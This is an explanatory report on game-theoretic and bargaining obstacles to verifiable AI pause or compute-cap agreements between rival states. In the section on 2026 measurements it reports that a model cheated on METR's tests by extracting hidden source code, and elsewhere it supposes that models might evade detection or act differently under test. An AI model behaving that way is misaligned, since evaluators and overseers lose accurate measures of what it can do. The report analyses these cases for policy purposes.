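# Verifiable agreements to restrain AI development when rivals disagree about future capability

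## What is a verifiable restraint agreement, and why is it hard to reach?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and their governments compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. A restraint agreement is a deal between these competitors to pause, slow or cap some of this work. A pause stops frontier capability from advancing for a set time or until some condition is met, while a cap lets development continue below a limit, usually on computing power. An agreement is verifiable when each party can check for itself that the others are keeping their commitments.

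Companies could make such an agreement among themselves, but most writers on the subject focus on states, especially the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the contest as one between two states because so few countries have the necessary chips and talent. It considers the most ambitious form of restraint, a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation where two of the paper's authors work, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Much of the theory in this field focuses on superintelligence because the stakes are clearest there. Its conclusions may not apply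 to a modest limit on next year's models.

Suppose a government announces that nobody on its territory will train a model above a certain size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND Corporation working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sets out what a rival would have to establish before relying on that announcement. The rival would need to know that the government's declared data centres (the ones it has reported and opened to checks) are doing what it claims, and that it has no large stock of AI chips elsewhere that it could use to break the rule. The paper also distinguishes following the rule from achieving its purpose. Inspectors might prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, but the model might still be dangerous.

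Such checks catch cheating, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board adds in *Verification of Frontier AI* that they also deter it and let a complying party show that it is complying. This last use matters because an honest state that cannot prove its compliance is in nearly as bad a position as one that cheats.

### Why compute is the usual point of control

Developers of a frontier model start with algorithms, which specify the model's structure and how it learns, and data, such as text, code and images. They then train the model on thousands of specialised chips, which process the data for weeks or months and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, which in practice means AI chips running over time. Engineers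 measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a cap on training would typically set a maximum total.

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a drive, perhaps without the owner ever noticing, but chips cannot be copied this way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues for focusing on compute because large AI projects need big, power-hungry installations that outsiders can detect, inspectors can count and measure the hardware, and suppliers can refuse to sell it. Developers also cannot easily do without compute, since the amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The supply chain is narrow, with TSMC in Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms.

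People worry about AI's capability, and MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and wants an international halt.) Most chips that run AI can also train it, so a state's claim that it is using a data centre only for inference needs checking. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, also rises as methods improve, so a limit fixed in FLOP permits more capability each year.

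### The race as a game

Suppose the checks work. To study whether rivals would then want the agreement, game theorists reduce the problem to two states, A and B. Without knowing the other's choice, each state chooses either to restrain itself or to advance. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

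| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A advances** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets a higher payoff by advancing, whether B restrains itself (4 instead of 3) or also advances (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a moratorium is hopeless usually have something like it in mind. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed out that shortly after the call for a prohibition, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. On this view, an American pause would give China the lead.

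The result depends on the 4 in the table, the prize for advancing alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute it. They think that a state which races ahead to superintelligence is likely to end up with a war or with a system it cannot control, so that it would rather hold back provided its rival does too. Their illustrative payoffs look like this, with A's again first:

| | B restrains | B advances |
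|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A advances** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Its older name is the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each leave to catch a hare alone. In this situation, mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by leaving it, but a mutual race is also stable because neither side wants to be the only one to stop. To choose restraint, each side needs enough confidence that the other will do the same.

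If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability q, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 10q, and advancing gives it 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is therefore better once q exceeds one in nine. This threshold is very low because restraining alone is only one point worse for A than a mutual race in this table. But Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as among the worst things that can happen to them. If the payoff for restraining alone is −20 instead of 0, A needs to be about 72% sure that B will restrain itself, so a stag hunt between great powers may require a good deal of reassurance.

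In a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other does, so verification is enough. It doesn't change the payoffs, but it lets each side see that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by advancing when its rival has stopped, so the agreement also needs a penalty, or a response fast enough to remove that gain.

Which of the two games states are playing depends on what they expect from AI. Katzke and Futerman start from a premise held by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, an uncontrolled system would threaten the state that built it, and the few people in charge of a controlled one could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists similar dangers: the United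 States could lose the race, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or AI itself could win. The argument is good against anyone who accepts the premise. But a government that expects AI to bring gradual and manageable advantages need not accept it, and for that government advancing alone may well be the best outcome.

Roussel and colleagues put this dependence into a formal model. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and leaves the loser with 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and catastrophe costs both sides C. With s for the probability that a racer avoids catastrophe (0.85) and P for a state's chance of winning when both sides behave alike, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too when

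C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

B, the boost from racing, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the contest's outcome. For two evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, so both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

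Raising σ to 0.2 lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less tempting when it may not decide anything. But if one side has a large lead, with a 90% chance of winning, and C is 2, the leader's best choice is to pause and the follower's is to race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion.

In this model, however, when both states choose to "pause", one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, but does so safely. The model therefore compares careful development with careless development. A true halt might attract states less, because it would delay superintelligence for everyone.

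Fearon (1995) raises an older objection to the stag hunt in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He thinks it "farfetched" that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. But a state that wants mutual restraint will say the same things in negotiations as a state that wants its rival to stop while it carries on, so state A does not know which kind it is facing.

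### Why rivals miss bargains that both would prefer

Fearon asked why rational states fight. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. He imagines two players dividing $100 who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so both prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. In general, if A would win with probability p and the sides' costs are c_A and c_B, both prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. Fearon did not apply this argument to AI, but it extends naturally. Racing costs money and adds to the risk of disaster, so there ought to be some set of limits that both rivals prefer to it. Fearon finds three things that could stop two sides from reaching an agreement they both prefer.

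Private information is something that one party knows about itself and has reason to hide or misstate. If both players in the example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but each wants a good deal and so has reason to exaggerate or conceal its strength. Fearon shows that if a side gives up nothing by making an announcement, the announcement doesn't change the risk of war, because the other side discounts it. In 1904 Russian leaders were nearly certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a claim without evidence, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

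In AI, the equivalent might be a follower that has found a way to train models with half the usual compute. It has a strong incentive to keep quiet while negotiators settle on a compute cap, because the cap will then constrain its rival more than itself. A developer without such a method might hint that it has one to win concessions. A developer that does have one cannot easily prove it without revealing the method.

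A commitment problem arises even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Neither can credibly promise peace, and playing the game repeatedly does not help because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate. Between states, a bargain is self-enforcing only if the gain in a state's chance of victory from attacking first rather than second is smaller than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If those costs are 20% each, and a state wins 80% of the time when it attacks and 30% when it is attacked, the 50-point advantage of attacking first exceeds the combined costs of 40 points, so no settlement is self-enforcing. Two states under a compute cap would be in the same position if each believed that a secret sprint of a few months could put it permanently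 ahead.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of the obstacles. Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, and control of the first superintelligence could be another, if the winner really takes everything. But states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that indivisibility is not really a separate obstacle. Two states that would fight over an indivisible prize would both prefer to draw lots for it, with the same odds that war would give them, and avoid the destruction of a war. The lottery fails because the loser would not honour the result. A draw to decide who may build superintelligence first would fail for the same reason, whether or not superintelligence can be shared.

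Powell's larger contribution is to explain how shifts in power over time can lead to war. Suppose A is weak today and everyone expects it to be strong tomorrow. To keep B from attacking while B has the advantage, A must offer B at least as much as B could get by fighting. A can hand over only so much today, so part of the offer has to be a promise about the future. But B can foresee that A will want to renegotiate once it is strong, so B may prefer to fight now. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could take by force. In Powell's simplest case, where fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and the states care a great deal about the future, B fights if A's chance of winning is expected to rise by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth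 of the prize, B fights if it expects a rise of more than 25 percentage points.

This argument holds even if A has no aggressive plans. In Fearon's version, the declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept more than it fears a later attack. A guarantee from the rising state would suit both of them, but *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that they know it would be worthless once that state is dominant.

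People expect AI to cause many shifts of this kind. For example, one party might keep building chip factories during a five-year pause on training. The other can foresee that when the pause ends, its rival will have several times its compute and a strong reason to demand better terms. It may therefore break the agreement in the second year, while the two are still evenly matched. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to the period before one state reaches superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the larger source of danger.

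Fearon notes that a rising state can have an interest in limiting the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. A compute cap is such a limit, and it could be credible because chips can be counted. But a limit works only if it is reliable and covers whatever is driving the shift in power. A cap on chips does not limit the strength a rival gains from better algorithms.

Powell also argues that learning more about a rival can make war more likely. Britain in the 1930s was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. War became more likely as Britain learned that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Inspections between AI rivals could also reveal that one side wants more than the other will concede.

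### Doubt about the rival and doubt about the technology

Rivals can disagree about each other, including how many chips China has, how good American companies' unreleased models are, and whether either government intends to race at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. Rivals can also disagree about AI itself, including whether more compute will keep producing more capability, at what point the gains will level off, and whether anyone can control the resulting systems.

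Fearon's theory treats these two disagreements differently. He gives three reasons why states might hold conflicting estimates of who would win a war: emotion might bias their leaders, analysts looking at the same technology might reach different conclusions because the world is complex, or one side might know something the other does not. He argues that only the last belongs in a strictly rational account, since two fully rational observers with the same information should arrive at the same probability. He finds honest disagreement about technology entirely plausible, but classes it as bounded rationality and sets it aside. This leaves out much of the disagreement about AI. Katzke and Futerman note that academics remain divided over when superintelligence might arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it, and much of the evidence in that debate is public.

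A good enough inspection can settle a dispute about the rival, because somebody already has the answer, but no inspection of a data centre can show where AI capability will level off, because nobody knows. Some information bears on both questions, however. A leading developer's unreleased results are private information about the rival and also evidence about the technology, so sharing them could narrow both disagreements.

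In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. Verification could lower the 20%, and below 10% the United States would do better to stop. But inspectors cannot check the 10%, because it is a judgement about the technology. If Chinese officials put the same risk at 1%, they would need far stronger assurances about American behaviour before they stopped, even if every declaration on both sides were true.

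## What happens when the parties disagree about how capable AI will become?

In that example, the two governments disagree only about the chance of losing control. Governments can also disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive, how decisive a lead in it would be, and which side would win a race. An official's view on one of these questions need not determine their view on the others. For example, an official might expect superintelligence within three years and still think it harmless.

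Several beliefs about AI affect what a government will agree to. A government that expects powerful AI around 2050 will think a five-year pause would prevent little. One that doubts a lead would be decisive expects to gain less by racing and to lose less if its rival cheats. A government will want more in return for stopping if it is confident of winning, and will accept less if it fears a catastrophe.

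### Forecasts and measurements in 2026

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. The group tracks a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 it estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project, 2026). At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Not all of the group's members expect it that soon. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his colleague Brendan Halstead put the chance that it would arrive by January 2030 at 60%, and by January 2035 at 80%.

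A much larger panel of AI experts expects a slower path. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

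The gap of about twenty years overstates the disagreement, because the two groups were forecasting different things. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, whereas the automated coder only has to write software. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it. But people still disagree when they answer the same narrow question. The Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

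Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts do not fall into two clear camps either. Recent progress has better matched the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts for next year, but 18 months of results are much weaker evidence about 2040.

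People also disagree about how much a lead would matter. If AI could do AI research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. METR (2025), which tests what AI systems can do on their own, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about this possibility. METR noted that some people expect such automation to transform the economy while others doubt it, and that experts interpret the same measurements of AI's research ability differently.

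The AI Futures Project cites an analysis in which Chinese models are about four months behind American ones on a combined benchmark index. The project suspects the true gap is larger, because it doubts that any Chinese model yet matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Better testing may not settle these disagreements, because estimates of even current capability can depend heavily on how results are scored. METR estimates an AI system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours,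 with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several informative long tasks. Long tasks are also scarce in the suite itself, which had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more out of 228 when METR (2026) enlarged it in January.

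METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the choice between them changes which company appears to be ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours, it would appear far ahead. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR reports that the company's review changed none of them. A rival government would have less reason to trust the arrangement.

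### A prize that both sides could divide

The following example is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Sides A and B can either race for a prize worth 1 or agree to divide it. Each side i believes that it would win a race with probability q_i and that a race would end in catastrophe with probability r_i. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Racing is therefore worth q_i(1 − r_i) to side i, which will accept any share at least that large. Since the shares add up to 1, an acceptable division exists only if

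q_A(1 − r_A) + q_B(1 − r_B) ≤ 1.

Suppose A puts its chance of winning the race at 70% and B puts its own at 50%. At least one of them is too optimistic, because their true chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Whether they can still reach an agreement depends on how dangerous they think the race is.

| Beliefs about catastrophe | A's minimum share | B's minimum share | Sum | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
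| Both say 10% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.08 | No |
| Both say 30% | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.84 | Yes |
| A says 0%, B says 30% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.05 | No |
| A says 30%, B says 0% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Yes |

If A and B share an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, they can reach a deal when it is at least one in six. If both put the risk at 30%, any share for A between 0.49 and 0.65 is acceptable to each side. In the last two rows, the sides swap risk estimates. A higher estimate lowers the sum more when it comes from the side more confident of winning, because that side expects more from the race. In this example that side is A, so persuading A of the danger helps more than persuading B.

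The calculation can also include beliefs about how decisive a win would be. If both sides put the risk at 10% but think the loser would keep 30% of the prize, A's minimum drops from 0.63 to about 0.52. B's stays at 0.45, so the two minimums total less than 1 and a deal becomes possible. If only B thinks the loser would keep 30%, neither minimum changes, because B sees even odds and expects half of the prize either way.

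A pause also delays the prize. If both sides discount the prize by 5% for each year of delay, a five-year pause shrinks the amount they can divide from 1 to about 0.77. Together they demand 0.84 at a 30% risk, so the deal in the second row fails.

The most important thing the example leaves out is that the parties may be unable to divide control of the most powerful AI. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reject the idea of bargaining over "shares of a pie" for this kind of technology, because the rewards may be so large that power shifts suddenly to whoever develops it.

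The parties may still be able to share some benefits in kind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two parties is neither too small nor too large.

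The example also assumes that each side's demand reflects what it believes, although A might claim a 70% chance of winning while privately believing 50%. It assumes that both sides would keep the bargain, which Fearon and Powell give reasons to doubt. Finally, it treats catastrophe as no worse than losing. Agreement becomes easier if catastrophe is worse. In the first row, A and B could reach a deal if they valued catastrophe at −0.4 instead of 0.

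### Does it help to know more about a rival?

Two formal models of technology races suggest that it can backfire for each side to learn how strong the other is, although this is the obvious remedy if overconfidence about winning prevents agreement.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

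Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams cut the most corners. If every team knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and equals Δ/e up to 1. A close rival then forces the leader to take risks. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

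| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capability. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. With private knowledge, a dangerous winner has to be a weak team, so every team in the race must be weak. With public knowledge, the danger arises if the top two teams are close in capability. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

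Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

e^(mk_i) / (e^(mk_i) + e^(mk_j)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88% chance when m is 20. Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, since a little less safety then buys a lot more chance of victory.

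In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, the order switches at m = 6. Public knowledge lowers risk when it reveals a wide gap, because the follower stops cutting corners in a contest it is unlikely to win. It raises risk when it reveals that two bitter rivals are nearly level in a race where a small lead decides the outcome. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of technology races, also finds that behavior depends on the gap and the degree of hostility. When rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids a risky technology until it has caught up.

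Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proving it, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of a narrow Soviet lead, and the United States rushed its own delayed satellite into orbit within four months. The missile case fits the model only loosely, because states in the model know the true range of capabilities their rival might have, while the Americans badly misjudged what the Soviets might have.

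Both models assume that the parties agree about the technology, including how decisive the race is and how much a given precaution reduces the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in later work. They point out that a state that considers the race indecisive might still cut corners if it thinks its rival disagrees. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes a similar problem, in which one side's reasonable hedging against uncertainty looks like aggression to the other.

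Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy. Disagreement about the probability of disaster should have much the same effect. A government that sees little danger will take fewer precautions, and its more worried rival will then take fewer too.

These models do not show that rivals should keep their capabilities secret from each other, because neither model lets the parties make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building the trust an agreement needs. Knowing whether a rival has stopped development is also different from knowing how capable its AI is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms, which face a stag hunt when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. When the firms cannot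 monitor one another properly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. This gives negotiators reason to favour checks that confirm a halt while revealing as little as possible about what each side's best AI systems can do, at least when the two sides are close in capability.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Not knowing who would win can also help the parties agree. In the divisible-prize example, if A and B each put their chance of winning at 50% and the risk of catastrophe at 10%, racing is worth 0.45 of the prize to each, so both would accept equal shares. Then A discovers a training method that raises its real chance to 80%. If A keeps this secret, it will demand at least 0.72 while B still demands 0.45, and no division satisfies both. If A can prove the discovery, B's demand falls to 0.18 and a deal is possible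 again, but A will no longer accept half.

Symmetric rules, such as the same cap for everyone, are therefore easiest to agree on before anyone knows who they will favour. But the uncertainty may end while the agreement is in force. If A had signed for an equal share and then made its discovery, it would have 0.5 under the agreement but expect 0.72 from a race, so it would need a reason beyond the original bargain to stay in.

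The United States and China already know something about their relative positions. The United States leads by several months, and the AI Futures Project considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute. An equal limit on chips would take away most of the American advantage, and American negotiators know this. They know much less about who will be ahead in ten years, so a symmetric rule might be easier to agree on for the distant future than for next year.

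Uncertainty about who will win also gives the parties no reason to stop. If A and B each expect to win half the time and see no danger, their demands add up to 1 and agreement gains them nothing. The gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe, so at least one of them has to believe there is a danger of one. RAND goes further in a report on its model of the race to AGI, concluding that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks. In the divisible example, one side's fear is enough only when the numbers are favourable, as in the last row of the first table.

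### A pause that waits for a trigger

Disagreement about dates might make a different kind of agreement possible. Suppose a treaty requires nothing of frontier developers today but obliges both sides to pause once AI reaches a defined level. A government that thinks this level is remote will expect to lose little by promising to pause. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median answers imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). If a government that shares this view would lose 10 units of growth from a pause, its expected loss is about 2 units, and it might make the promise in return for a modest trade concession. A government that expects AGI in a few years and fears it would value that promise far more.

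When the parties disagree about how capable AI will become, they put different values on the same promise of restraint, which leaves room for a trade. Disagreement about who would win makes a trade harder, because both parties want the same prize and the shares they expect add up to more than the whole.

A government that expects powerful AI soon but thinks it harmless would be less willing to accept such a treaty, because it would expect to have to pause. It might accept a trigger based on evidence of danger, such as an AI system resisting its developer's control, but that evidence would be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. After a year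 with little detected misbehavior, the parties could therefore disagree about whether AI systems were safe or were hiding what they did.

Capability triggers are hard to define. Nobody has a test that compares an AI with leading professionals in every non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. Two governments could likewise appoint a panel to decide, but they would then argue about who sits on it. The trigger would also have to come before AI reached that level, because such a system would already be what the worried side wanted to prevent.

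The automated coder is one candidate, but the AI Futures Project has had trouble connecting it to anything measurable. It says it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, and Kokotajlo puts the threshold at a factor of 20. His median estimate of the present speed-up is 2, with 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while an internal survey at Anthropic in April gave an average of 4. The group also uses company revenue, which is easier to count but depends on things other than capability, including how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

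Parties that agree on a measure might still disagree about the result. If a treaty had required a pause at a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed the limit on two of METR's three estimates and fallen well short on the one that follows METR's standard method. Negotiators could fix the scoring rule in advance, but if cheating counted as failure, a capable model that cheated on hard tasks would score low, and a developer that wanted to avoid the pause would have no reason to train it to stop. The treaty could instead take effect when any one of the three estimates passed the limit. This would catch more real advances but also produce more false alarms, so the sceptical government, which signed because it thought a pause was unlikely, would lose its reason for signing.

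A trigger that seems remote can also come close quickly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A sceptic who had agreed to a trigger like this, expecting to give up little, would then face a real sacrifice and have a strong reason to dispute the measurement.

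By then both sides would also need a working inspection system. Building one takes money and access to data centres years in advance, and a government that signed because it never expected to pause has little reason to provide either.

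## How does uncertainty about AI compare with uncertainty about weapons?

Governments have negotiated limits on warships, missiles and biological weapons without knowing exactly how strong their rivals were. If uncertainty about AI were of the same kind, the methods that made some of those agreements possible might also work for AI.

| | Weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the missing knowledge?** | Mostly the owner, who knows its own arsenal | Developers know their chips and methods, but nobody knows what future systems will do |
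| **Does counting objects reveal strength?** | Fairly well for battleships, badly for germs | Counting chips reveals compute, which is only part of capability |
| **What settles the question?** | Tests show whether a weapon works, and a war shows who is stronger | Tests measure existing systems imperfectly, and the largest questions may stay open until the end of the race |
| **How fast can the balance shift?** | Over years for a fleet, faster where a state can convert civilian equipment | Over weeks or months, if a developer already has the chips |
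| **Does the technology endanger its owner?** | Through accidents, which leaders have usually accepted | Possibly on a far larger scale, if developers lose control |

Nikita Khrushchev knew he was exaggerating Soviet missile production in the late 1950s, and an American with access to the production reports would have known it too. An AI developer can report its chips, data and training methods, but it cannot say with confidence what its next model will be able to do, or whether the model will follow instructions, until it has built and tested the model.

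States can misjudge what their own weapons will achieve. Russian leaders in 1904 knew their own forces but were still wrong to be nearly certain of beating Japan. AI developers can train small models to predict roughly how a large one will perform, and they see results before outsiders do. An AI rival therefore has secrets, as a military rival does, in addition to the uncertainty about the technology itself.

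Tests also resolve less uncertainty about AI than about weapons, because an AI system may behave differently in a test than in use, while a missile's range does not depend on whether it is being measured. The result can even depend on how the test is scored. METR, for example, derived three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs.

### Why ignorance alone does not prevent a bargain

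In Fearon's $100 example, even odds left both players a wide range of settlements that they preferred to fighting. That range is the same whether the 50% estimate comes from years of intelligence work or from having no idea, so two governments that both admit they cannot tell who would win an AI race could still find a deal. Ignorance makes a deal harder indirectly, because governments can make very different guesses when they have no evidence to narrow the gap.

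War supplies that evidence, but does terrible harm. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models a war as a random walk, in which the advantage shifts back and forth from battle to battle while the two sides bargain. The sides begin with different beliefs about who would win if they fought to the end, and *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (Smith and Stam, 2006) describes this disagreement as one of the basic causes of war in the model.

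A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fighting can narrow such a gap. Suppose A believes it will win 75% of battles and B believes A will win 25%. Each holds its belief about as firmly as if it had seen four battles. They then fight ten battles and win five each. By the usual rule for updating on evidence, A's estimate falls to 57% and B's rises to 43%. After forty evenly split battles, the estimates are 52% and 48%, so little disagreement remains. Smith and Stam find that later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one, as one would expect if the sides learn more from long wars.

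Two armies can learn from early battles and make peace before fighting another. In an AI race, new models and benchmark scores also give each side some idea of who is ahead. They are much weaker evidence of whether the leader's advantage will become decisive or whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligence. If rivals find out only when someone builds one, the winner may no longer need to bargain, or may have lost control of the system. Rivals could learn enough to make a deal before then only if smaller failures and successes were a good guide to what happens with a superintelligence.

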